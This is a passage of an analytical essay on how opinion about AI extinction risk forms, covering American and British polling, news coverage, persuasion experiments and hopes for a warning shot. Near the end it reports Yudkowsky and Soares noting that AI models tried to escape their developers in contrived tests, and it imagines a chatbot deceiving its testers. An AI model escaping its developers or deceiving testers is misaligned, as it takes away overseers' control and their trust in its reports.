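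After the tournament's results came out, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, as if the tournament were evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. He had considered whether bad incentives or incompetent forecasters could explain the tournament's low estimates, and decided that they couldn't. He was moved by the fact that capable people disagreed, but he went no further because the sceptics' reasoning, as McCluskey described it, made him trust them less.

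None of these three gave an opponent's argument as the main reason for the change. Bengio and Patel responded to what AI could do, and Alexander to what other people believed. But people who shift from 10% to 8% after a good conversation seldom announce it, so these three are not a random sample.

Other people's opinions also mattered in the adversarial collaboration. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had emerged. That is sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for the others, as the students did in the smoke-filled room, a group's opinion could stay the same for years and then shift quickly.

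## What opinion polls show about the public

In the best American series of polls that repeat the same question, concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has changed little overall since. If better AI steadily alarmed the public, concern should have risen year after year. Few such series exist, and as Our World in Data points out, most surveys on AI capture opinion only at a single moment.

Concern is also only one measure of whether a controversy has grown, so salience and polarisation need evidence of their own.

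### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. For the latest round, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
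|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| More concerned, ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More concerned, ages 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Nearly all of the national rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became popular. The national figure stayed within two points over the next three years, even as AI improved greatly. From 2023 to 2026, changes among age groups cancelled each other out, with concern rising 13 points among adults under 30 and falling 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

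Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to job losses. The polling company YouGov has asked specifically how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. YouGov found 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that the figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April.

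The polls since late 2024 for which YouGov gives details each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 6 points (the square root of 4² + 4²). The fall to 36% and the later recovery are therefore probably real, but the last rise, from 43% to 45%, could be chance. Fear of extinction fell for more than a year while AI was improving, and by spring 2026 it had only returned to about where it started. The 2023 starting point may be slightly high, because YouGov first asked two other questions that could have influenced the answers.

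Americans have recently become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question and found a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Yet people seem to expect AI to take mostly other people's jobs, since the share of workers who worry about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI has barely moved in YouGov's polls, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in April 2026.

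### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after insiders at AI companies had warned publicly that it could kill everyone. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll by the firm Public First for Politico, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the university's own poll. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and the magazine The Argument had asked about the same fear in earlier polls. Jain (2026) discusses The Argument's poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

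| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
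| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The 53% from October 2025 and the 63% from September 2026 come from differently worded questions, so they don't establish a ten-point rise in a year. Yahoo/YouGov asked how likely it was that AI *will* destroy humanity, while Public First asked about the risk that it *could*. Someone who puts the chance at 15% might call that both a moderate risk and an unlikely event. Without the 26% who chose "moderate", Politico's 63% falls to 37%, made up of 20% who called the risk "significant" and 17% who called destruction "almost certain".

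The answer options also affect poll results. The two YouGov results imply that more people think AI will probably destroy humanity than are even somewhat concerned about it. One likely reason is that the April poll had a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, and the Yahoo poll did not. Leaving those people out raises the share who were concerned from 45% to 55% (45/82), close to the Yahoo figure.

Respondents to the Yahoo poll also accepted predictions that are hard to reconcile. Sixty-one percent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have agreed with both. Sixty percent expected AI to help with problems like curing cancer. Many respondents may have been judging whether each prediction sounded plausible, without having a settled forecast of their own.

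Two other autumn polls asked about the pace of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and published the results in October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

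In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Comparing the two polls provides only weak evidence that the September warnings calmed people down, because different pollsters get different results even in the same week. Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it repeated its own question. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. These results provide no evidence that the warnings made people gloomier about AI in general, though the question wasn't about extinction.

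### How many people want a halt

Wording has an even larger effect when pollsters ask about policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that paired the same temporary ban with different alternatives. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed bill in September.

| Poll | What respondents chose between | Support for a halt |
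|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 21% |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for the pace of development, including stopping until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Politico/Public First | A pause because AI is "good enough", or continuing because of the benefits | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation, or the same ban | 63% |
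| Data for Progress | Supporting or opposing a bill to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence | 68% |

Depending on the poll, either a fifth or two-thirds of voters want a halt. A ban wins easily when the only alternative is no rules, but loses by three to one against mandatory standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, another 47% wanted companies to slow down, which was most of the people who didn't choose a halt.

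Demand for some kind of control is much more stable. In YouGov's April poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Such broad agreement is evidence that people are concerned about AI, but it hardly shows that they are divided over it.

Some of these pollsters also campaign on AI policy. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it asked about this using a statement that few people would reject. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that extinction was among the strongest reasons against developing advanced AI, but respondents were rating reasons the campaign group had supplied. Polls from interested sponsors can still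 be informative. The AI Policy Institute published its full wording and attached counterarguments to most of its policy options, and its finding that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI is close to Pew's 52%.

### Whether AI divides the parties

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans who felt this way then fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%, while concern among Democrats grew steadily to 51%. These changes largely cancelled out, so the national average hardly moved.

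Polls since then usually find Democrats more worried, by amounts that depend on the subject.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
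| Development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

The rows come from different questions, so they do not show that a gap has grown from 1 point to 25. They suggest that voters in both parties mostly agree there is a danger, but disagree more about whether to slow down. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, so answers to a question about speed partly reflect opinions of him. Landymore (2026) notes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the 17% who consider destruction almost certain are split evenly between Harris and Trump voters.

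In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at it. Voters who get no clear guidance from their party have less reason to divide along party lines.

Republican and Democratic voters so far agree more than they disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, but this could change. In 1997 they were almost equally likely to believe that global warming had begun, and they later split sharply. They are already sharply divided over some uses of AI. In a spring 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of Republicans but only 27% of Democrats were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons.

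### A fear that seldom decides votes

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. So among those who thought extinction was likely, only about one in fourteen ranked AI in their top two.

The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. Someone who can't pay the rent may name prices and health care and still care a great deal about AI. Others may not name AI because they think no candidate would do anything about it. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical while voters see no effect on their own lives. Jain compares AI risk with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If that comparison holds,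 salience could rise quickly after a crisis. A single poll can't show whether it is rising already, and this one came before the September warnings.

Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI. In YouGov's April poll, 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, while at least 37% were very concerned about each of the 15 other harms in the poll.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
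|---|---|
| Misleading deepfake video and audio | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% |
| End of the human race | 18% |

The public's worry about oversight is closer to the concerned side's case than the extinction figure suggests, since that case centers on losing control of AI. But respondents may have been thinking of something like a computer rejecting a loan application. When Quinnipiac asked people which danger concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously.

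Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, provoke more practical opposition. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed one in their own community, with electricity costs and water use among the main reasons. Residents can go to a local meeting and try to stop a data centre, so Martin's observation about fluoridation, that disputes flare up where a local decision is due, fits this opposition better than fear of a future superintelligence. This anger may bring people into politics about AI, but it is weak evidence that they have joined the argument about AGI.

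### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, compared 25 countries using Pew's question about AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In 15 countries, the largest group felt both equally. The comparison covers a single year, so it can't show whether concern is growing worldwide.

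Britain has a longer polling series. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share of people who named AI among the top threats to human survival rose by ten points in 2023, after six years of tracking. Pew's American figure also jumped between 2022 and 2023, so the spread of ChatGPT and the publicity around it probably affected both countries. Because the two countries share a language and much of their news, these polls are not strong evidence about the rest of the world.

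### What a worried answer is worth

People can tell a pollster that AI may destroy humanity without having to act on it, and many who give worried answers also use the technology. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year, while the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to more than half. Only 27% had never used AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots helpful.

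This doesn't prove that the worry is insincere, since one person who gives up ChatGPT will not make superintelligence any less likely. It does mean that we can't predict from a poll what people would sacrifice. Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback when it asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. But slower development is easy to accept for someone who isn't waiting for a medical treatment or investing in an AI company.

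Many respondents also know little about the subject. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of the 5,154 adults surveyed said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about what random guessing would produce. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. People who say they know a lot about AI are therefore not necessarily better informed. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

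Polls can give opposite answers even to a simple question, such as whether young people are more worried than old people. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found concern at 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those 65 and over. In the same month, Pew found 55% among adults under 30 and 59% among those 65 and over. AP-NORC found in September that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. The AI Policy Institute recruited from online panels that anyone can join, whereas Pew and NORC select their panels at random, which usually makes them more reliable. The polls also used different age bands and questions. Pew's series is the best evidence that the young have become more worried, because it compares answers to the same question over time.

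## What news coverage and persuasion do to opinion

American concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people tried ChatGPT and the news filled with stories about it. Polls can't show whether using ChatGPT or following the news about it made Americans more worried. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of news coverage by counting stories and by running experiments in which they choose what people read.

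### Three theories of attention

In a 1972 essay that the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public alarm reflects a regular cycle more than it reflects real conditions:

1. Experts and interest groups worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can soon solve the problem.
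3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. They become discouraged, bored or uncomfortable, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background and sometimes recaptures attention, while agencies created at its peak carry on working.

Downs didn't expect interest in every problem to fade this way. The problems people lose interest in usually hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a few powerful ones, and aren't exciting to watch. AI has seriously hurt few people so far and benefits many, so interest in its dangers should have faded after 2023, unless new models kept the subject exciting.

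The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed in the early 1980s that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of coverage, regardless of the stories' content. Repeated stories keep people thinking about the risk, and reassurance may not cancel their fear. Weinberg, who coined "trans-scientific", remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If Mazur's theory is right, heavy coverage of AI should increase opposition to it even when the stories are balanced.

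*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes a longer chain, in which scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends all pass on news of a risk, and each strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. The public response depends on how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, what images it calls up, and what people think the event means for the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can cause a great deal, because it suggests that nobody is in control. By the same logic, a chatbot that deceives its testers could alarm people far more than the damage it did would justify.

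This account is hard to test because it can explain either a strong or a weak public reaction. If people react strongly, the chain amplified the risk, and if they show little concern, as they do about radon gas in their homes, the chain weakened it. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a framework and left open whether a full theory could predict public reactions.

### Counting the stories

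The longest recent count is in a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one term from a list of AI words and one from a list of risk words, and found 7,787. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, increasing especially sharply after 2022.

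Most of that 25-fold rise is not about machines escaping control. Shen used a topic model, a program that groups articles by the words they share, and matched the topics to seven kinds of AI risk from an existing catalogue. Four kinds appeared regularly: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Failures of AI systems themselves, including severe ones, were a separate category that did not appear regularly. The newspaper may still have printed such stories, because a topic model can miss a small subject. The labels are also rough, since the peaks in "misinformation" came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act.

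Shen's figures also can't show whether the average AI story became more alarmed, since AI coverage as a whole was growing. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) offers better evidence, from a search of AI articles for groups of words that signal danger, such as those used in warnings. The share of articles with at least one such signal rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards, a modest change in tone compared with the growth in volume. The word "safe" could count as a signal, so some of these articles may have been reassuring.

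The tone of coverage has not changed the same way everywhere. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* covers 1,466 news items, 69% of them from the last two years of the period, and describes a shift from concern to optimism after ChatGPT. Two outlets published about 55% of the items, so the shift may partly reflect their editorial choices. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of headlines around the world, which found that most were neutral and that more of the rest were negative than positive. Outlets in richer countries were more often negative, while those in poorer countries put more emphasis on innovation.

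Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for recurring ways of talking about AI in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three main debates: how engineers should make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. The second debate resembles the split between "tool" and "agent" that Field found among researchers. Anthis and colleagues think nuanced positions are hard to promote because people tend to default to one familiar frame. Their data can't show how many readers adopted the ideas in circulation.

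### How the theories fare

Attention to AI's risks in general had not faded by 2025, which counts against a simple reading of Downs. Fear of extinction fits Downs better, since in YouGov's polls it fell for more than a year after April 2023, though it had recovered by April 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement of May 2023. The public may have gone through a short cycle of alarm about extinction during a much longer rise of interest in AI.

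Newspapers may also be the wrong place to look for the attention cycle. In *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies*, Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele (2012) studied a nanotechnology event that English-language print media almost ignored and online media covered more. They suggested that online media might not follow the same cycle as print. Much of the argument about AGI takes place on podcasts and social media, which a count of *Wall Street Journal* articles leaves out.

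Mazur's theory fits the evidence less well, since coverage of AI risk kept growing after 2023 but general concern in Pew's polls hardly changed. Mazur, however, judged public reaction by such things as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters, so the polls don't quite test his theory. *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) tested it on biotechnology by examining media content and public reactions in a single study, and the data didn't support it. A fair test for AI would compare protests with the volume of news over time and rule out the possibility that the protests caused the coverage.

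The news coverage of Adam Raine's suicide fits the amplification framework well. Raine was a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until newspapers covered his death in late August 2025. Years of warnings from famous scientists had produced no similar rise. Parents could easily imagine such a death, and it suggested that companies did not control their products. The timing alone doesn't prove that the coverage caused the searches, and a search doesn't show what the person wanted the government to do.

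### Forecasters after ChatGPT

Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, argued that people see AGI as the greatest and fastest-growing existential risk. The evidence is mostly forecasts made between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 20 July 2023 on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Mandel didn't run an experiment.

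In those months the median forecaster's probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. To meet the site's test for this, a machine had to beat at least two of three graduate students on a two-hour exam. The expected date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, moved from July 2050 to August 2038. This second forecast does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

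Mandel also compared forecasts of what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. Forecasters gave AI 41%, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change 5% and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, which is impossible if each catastrophe has one cause. Different groups answered each question, so the numbers don't form one consistent forecast, and AI's lead over nuclear war may be less reliable than it looks.

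Mandel's claim that experts and the public agree is also weak. It rests on a median estimate of a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 among 912 college graduates, compared with 3% among AI experts. Such estimates can change enormously depending on how the question is presented. Concern also did not rise everywhere in 2023. In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell that year.

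### Whether extinction stories distract people

Some critics want less coverage of existential risk because they think it draws attention away from the harms AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such coverage has this effect on readers.

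They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The February and June participants were American, and half of those in May were British. Some people read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

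The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none. The *p* value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
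| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.05 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of present harms in only one case, so there is little evidence that extinction stories distracted them from those harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June. The headlines did make existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is a small effect for five alarming headlines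 in a row. Whatever they had read, participants in June rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Readers can apparently worry about both extinction and documented harms. But newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to compare budgets or committee agendas before and after 2023, and then show that talk of extinction caused any change.

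### Trying to persuade researchers

Hoes and Gilardi's participants were ordinary internet users. Field ran a similar experiment on researchers, assigning each at random to one of four short readings. One, by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. Another was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, served as the control because it didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

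Their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, and their agreement that researchers should worry about them rose slightly, but both changes could be due to chance. Field takes the similar response to such different texts as a sign that researchers hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Before reading, their answers typically varied by more than a point on the five-point scale. With so few people, Field could easily have missed a shift of 0.28 points, the size Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of participants. People who answer a question twice within a few minutes may also want to seem consistent.

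Some of the comments explain the resistance better than the averages do. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, and pointed out that the same reasoning would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Both were rejecting a particular argument, and a better one might have persuaded them. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but the texts differed in content as well as author, so this doesn't show that his reputation was the reason.

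### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for groups that want the public to press for AI regulation, tested which messages might persuade people to do so. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

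Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth of the six themes.

This method measures preferences between messages, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Participants didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's opinion of AI changed. Even the winning theme may not lead to action. In the group's own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

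Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to things that resemble their own lives. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than the ones about existential risk, so avoidance of death can't fully explain the result. Each theme had only three messages, so wording could also have affected the ranking. For example, one oddly phrased message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

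None of these experiments attributed the same warning to different people or told participants which party supported it, so they can't show whether a Republican senator would persuade Republican voters better than a computer scientist would. Kasperson and colleagues expected the messenger to matter a great deal, since people tend to believe an independent scientist more readily than an industry's press release. The heads of AI companies would be an unusual case because they are industry sources whose warnings seem to go against their own interests, unless the audience thinks the warnings are marketing.

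### Giving both sides equal space

Reporters often quote one expert on each side of a dispute. Suppose 97 out of 100 experts think a technology is safe. A reporter who always quotes one supporter and one critic would write much the same story if only 50 thought so. Readers therefore can't tell from this format how many experts are on each side. In Bayes' rule, the format has a likelihood ratio of 1. Giving both sides equal space would badly misrepresent climate science, where sceptical papers are very rare.

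AI experts are divided, but how much space a reporter should give the concerned ones depends on which survey question the reporter uses. They should get over a third if they are the researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. They should get almost none based on the UCL team's question about researchers' greatest worry, and about three-quarters based on Field's question about whether technical researchers should be concerned.

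Many researchers are optimistic about AI but don't rule out disaster. A debate between someone who expects doom and someone who finds the idea absurd also leaves out these researchers' views, even if the moderator divides the time fairly.

Reporters can reduce the distortion by asking every source for a probability and a date, quoting someone with a moderate view, and giving the wording of survey questions. They can't remove it, because they still have to decide who counts as an expert. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'.

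Accurate reporting that experts disagree might alarm the public. Kasperson and colleagues argued that when experts argue in public, people begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and those who already feared it become more worried. A fair article about AI risk could therefore leave readers more frightened than the average expert it quotes.

### Knowledge and group loyalty

People who know more about a subject can disagree more about it. In 2012 the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that, among about 1,500 Americans, people with different cultural values were most divided over climate change when they had the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. Among people who favoured equality and community, those who scored higher on knowledge and numeracy were slightly more worried about the climate. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, those who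 scored higher were less worried.

Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so people use their knowledge to defend their group's position. A simpler possibility is that well-informed people follow politics more closely and know better what their side is supposed to think. An earlier experiment by Kahan's group is closer to the case of AI because it concerned nanotechnology, which few participants knew much about. Opinions differed by cultural group among participants who read balanced arguments about it, but not among those who read nothing.

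The polls so far can't show whether knowledge divides people about AI in this way. Pollsters would have to test people's knowledge, record their party, and check whether the parties differ most among the best informed. The polls from 2024 to 2026 mostly report concern by party or by how much people say they know, and the Rutgers quiz showed how unreliable people's own estimates of their knowledge are. There was also hardly a party gap to widen in June 2025, when Republicans and Democrats were within a point of each other on Pew's question.

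This could change if opinions about AI become a sign of party membership, and news coverage might contribute to that split. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analyses how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning. If outlets with different politics stress different risks, their audiences could each learn a lot about AI but learn about different risks. In Field's survey, researchers who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned, but Field didn't ask whether politics made a difference.

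### How long the effects last

The experiments on AI mostly measure opinions minutes after people read something. Hoes and Gilardi showed the headlines and measured opinions in the same session, and Field did not check whether the slight shifts lasted. A quarter-point shift could vanish by the next morning or build up over months of similar headlines. Participants also read one side at a time, whereas in ordinary life people also hear the other side's replies.

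The national polls suggest that lasting change in opinion is possible. The general concern that appeared in 2023 was still there in 2026, long after any single story had left the news. Fear of extinction was less stable. But polls can't show how much of either was due to news coverage, because the people who read the stories were also using AI products. A stronger study would randomly assign people to receive regular articles about either AI risk or another topic for several months, then question both groups again a year later.

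Publicity can also have effects that a survey would miss. *No Fracking Way!*, by Vasi, Walker and colleagues, used internet searches, social media posts and newspaper articles to trace the influence of *Gasland*, a documentary critical of hydraulic fracturing for gas. The film increased public discussion of fracturing and contributed to local protests between 2010 and 2013. Residents could act on their concerns because the wells were near their homes and local officials had some say over them. A film about superintelligence might frighten as many people without giving them an obvious place to protest.

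## What incidents and insider warnings do to the debate

Researchers can show people alarming headlines in an experiment, but they can't arrange a real break-in by AI systems or a real resignation. Such events are natural tests of what changes people's minds. They have no control group, so researchers can at best compare what people said before and after, looking as carefully for people who kept their views as for those who changed them.

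### The hope for a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that some people expect to persuade others of the danger. They hope it would succeed where argument has failed, since many sceptics say they would respond to a demonstration. There are precedents in the ozone hole, which gave new urgency to treaty talks, and Three Mile Island, which was followed by rising opposition to nuclear plants.

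Someone who doesn't believe that worse could follow will see an incident as a fault that engineers have since fixed, not as a warning. Sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to raise their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25% if AI incidents escalated until they had killed 100,000 people or done $10 billion of damage. Their answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for a disaster on that scale, so an incident that killed nobody should hardly change their estimate.

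In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that people have already met a series of warnings with "a collective shrug". Models had tried to escape from their developers, but only occasionally and in contrived tests. They predict that when models try harder, "it won't be news". They also expect any clear disaster to come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, so that people draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a plague, AI companies could ask for permission to build defences faster. The possibility that COVID leaked from a laboratory could have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most did not.

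They accept that a shock can produce a harsh response if officials already wanted one, as when the United States invaded Iraq after attacks organised from Afghanistan. The Option Space, a newsletter that examined warning shots in other fields, likewise concluded that such shocks don't readily lead to international agreements. To reach one, rival countries also need compatible interests and a remedy they can use quickly.

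### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

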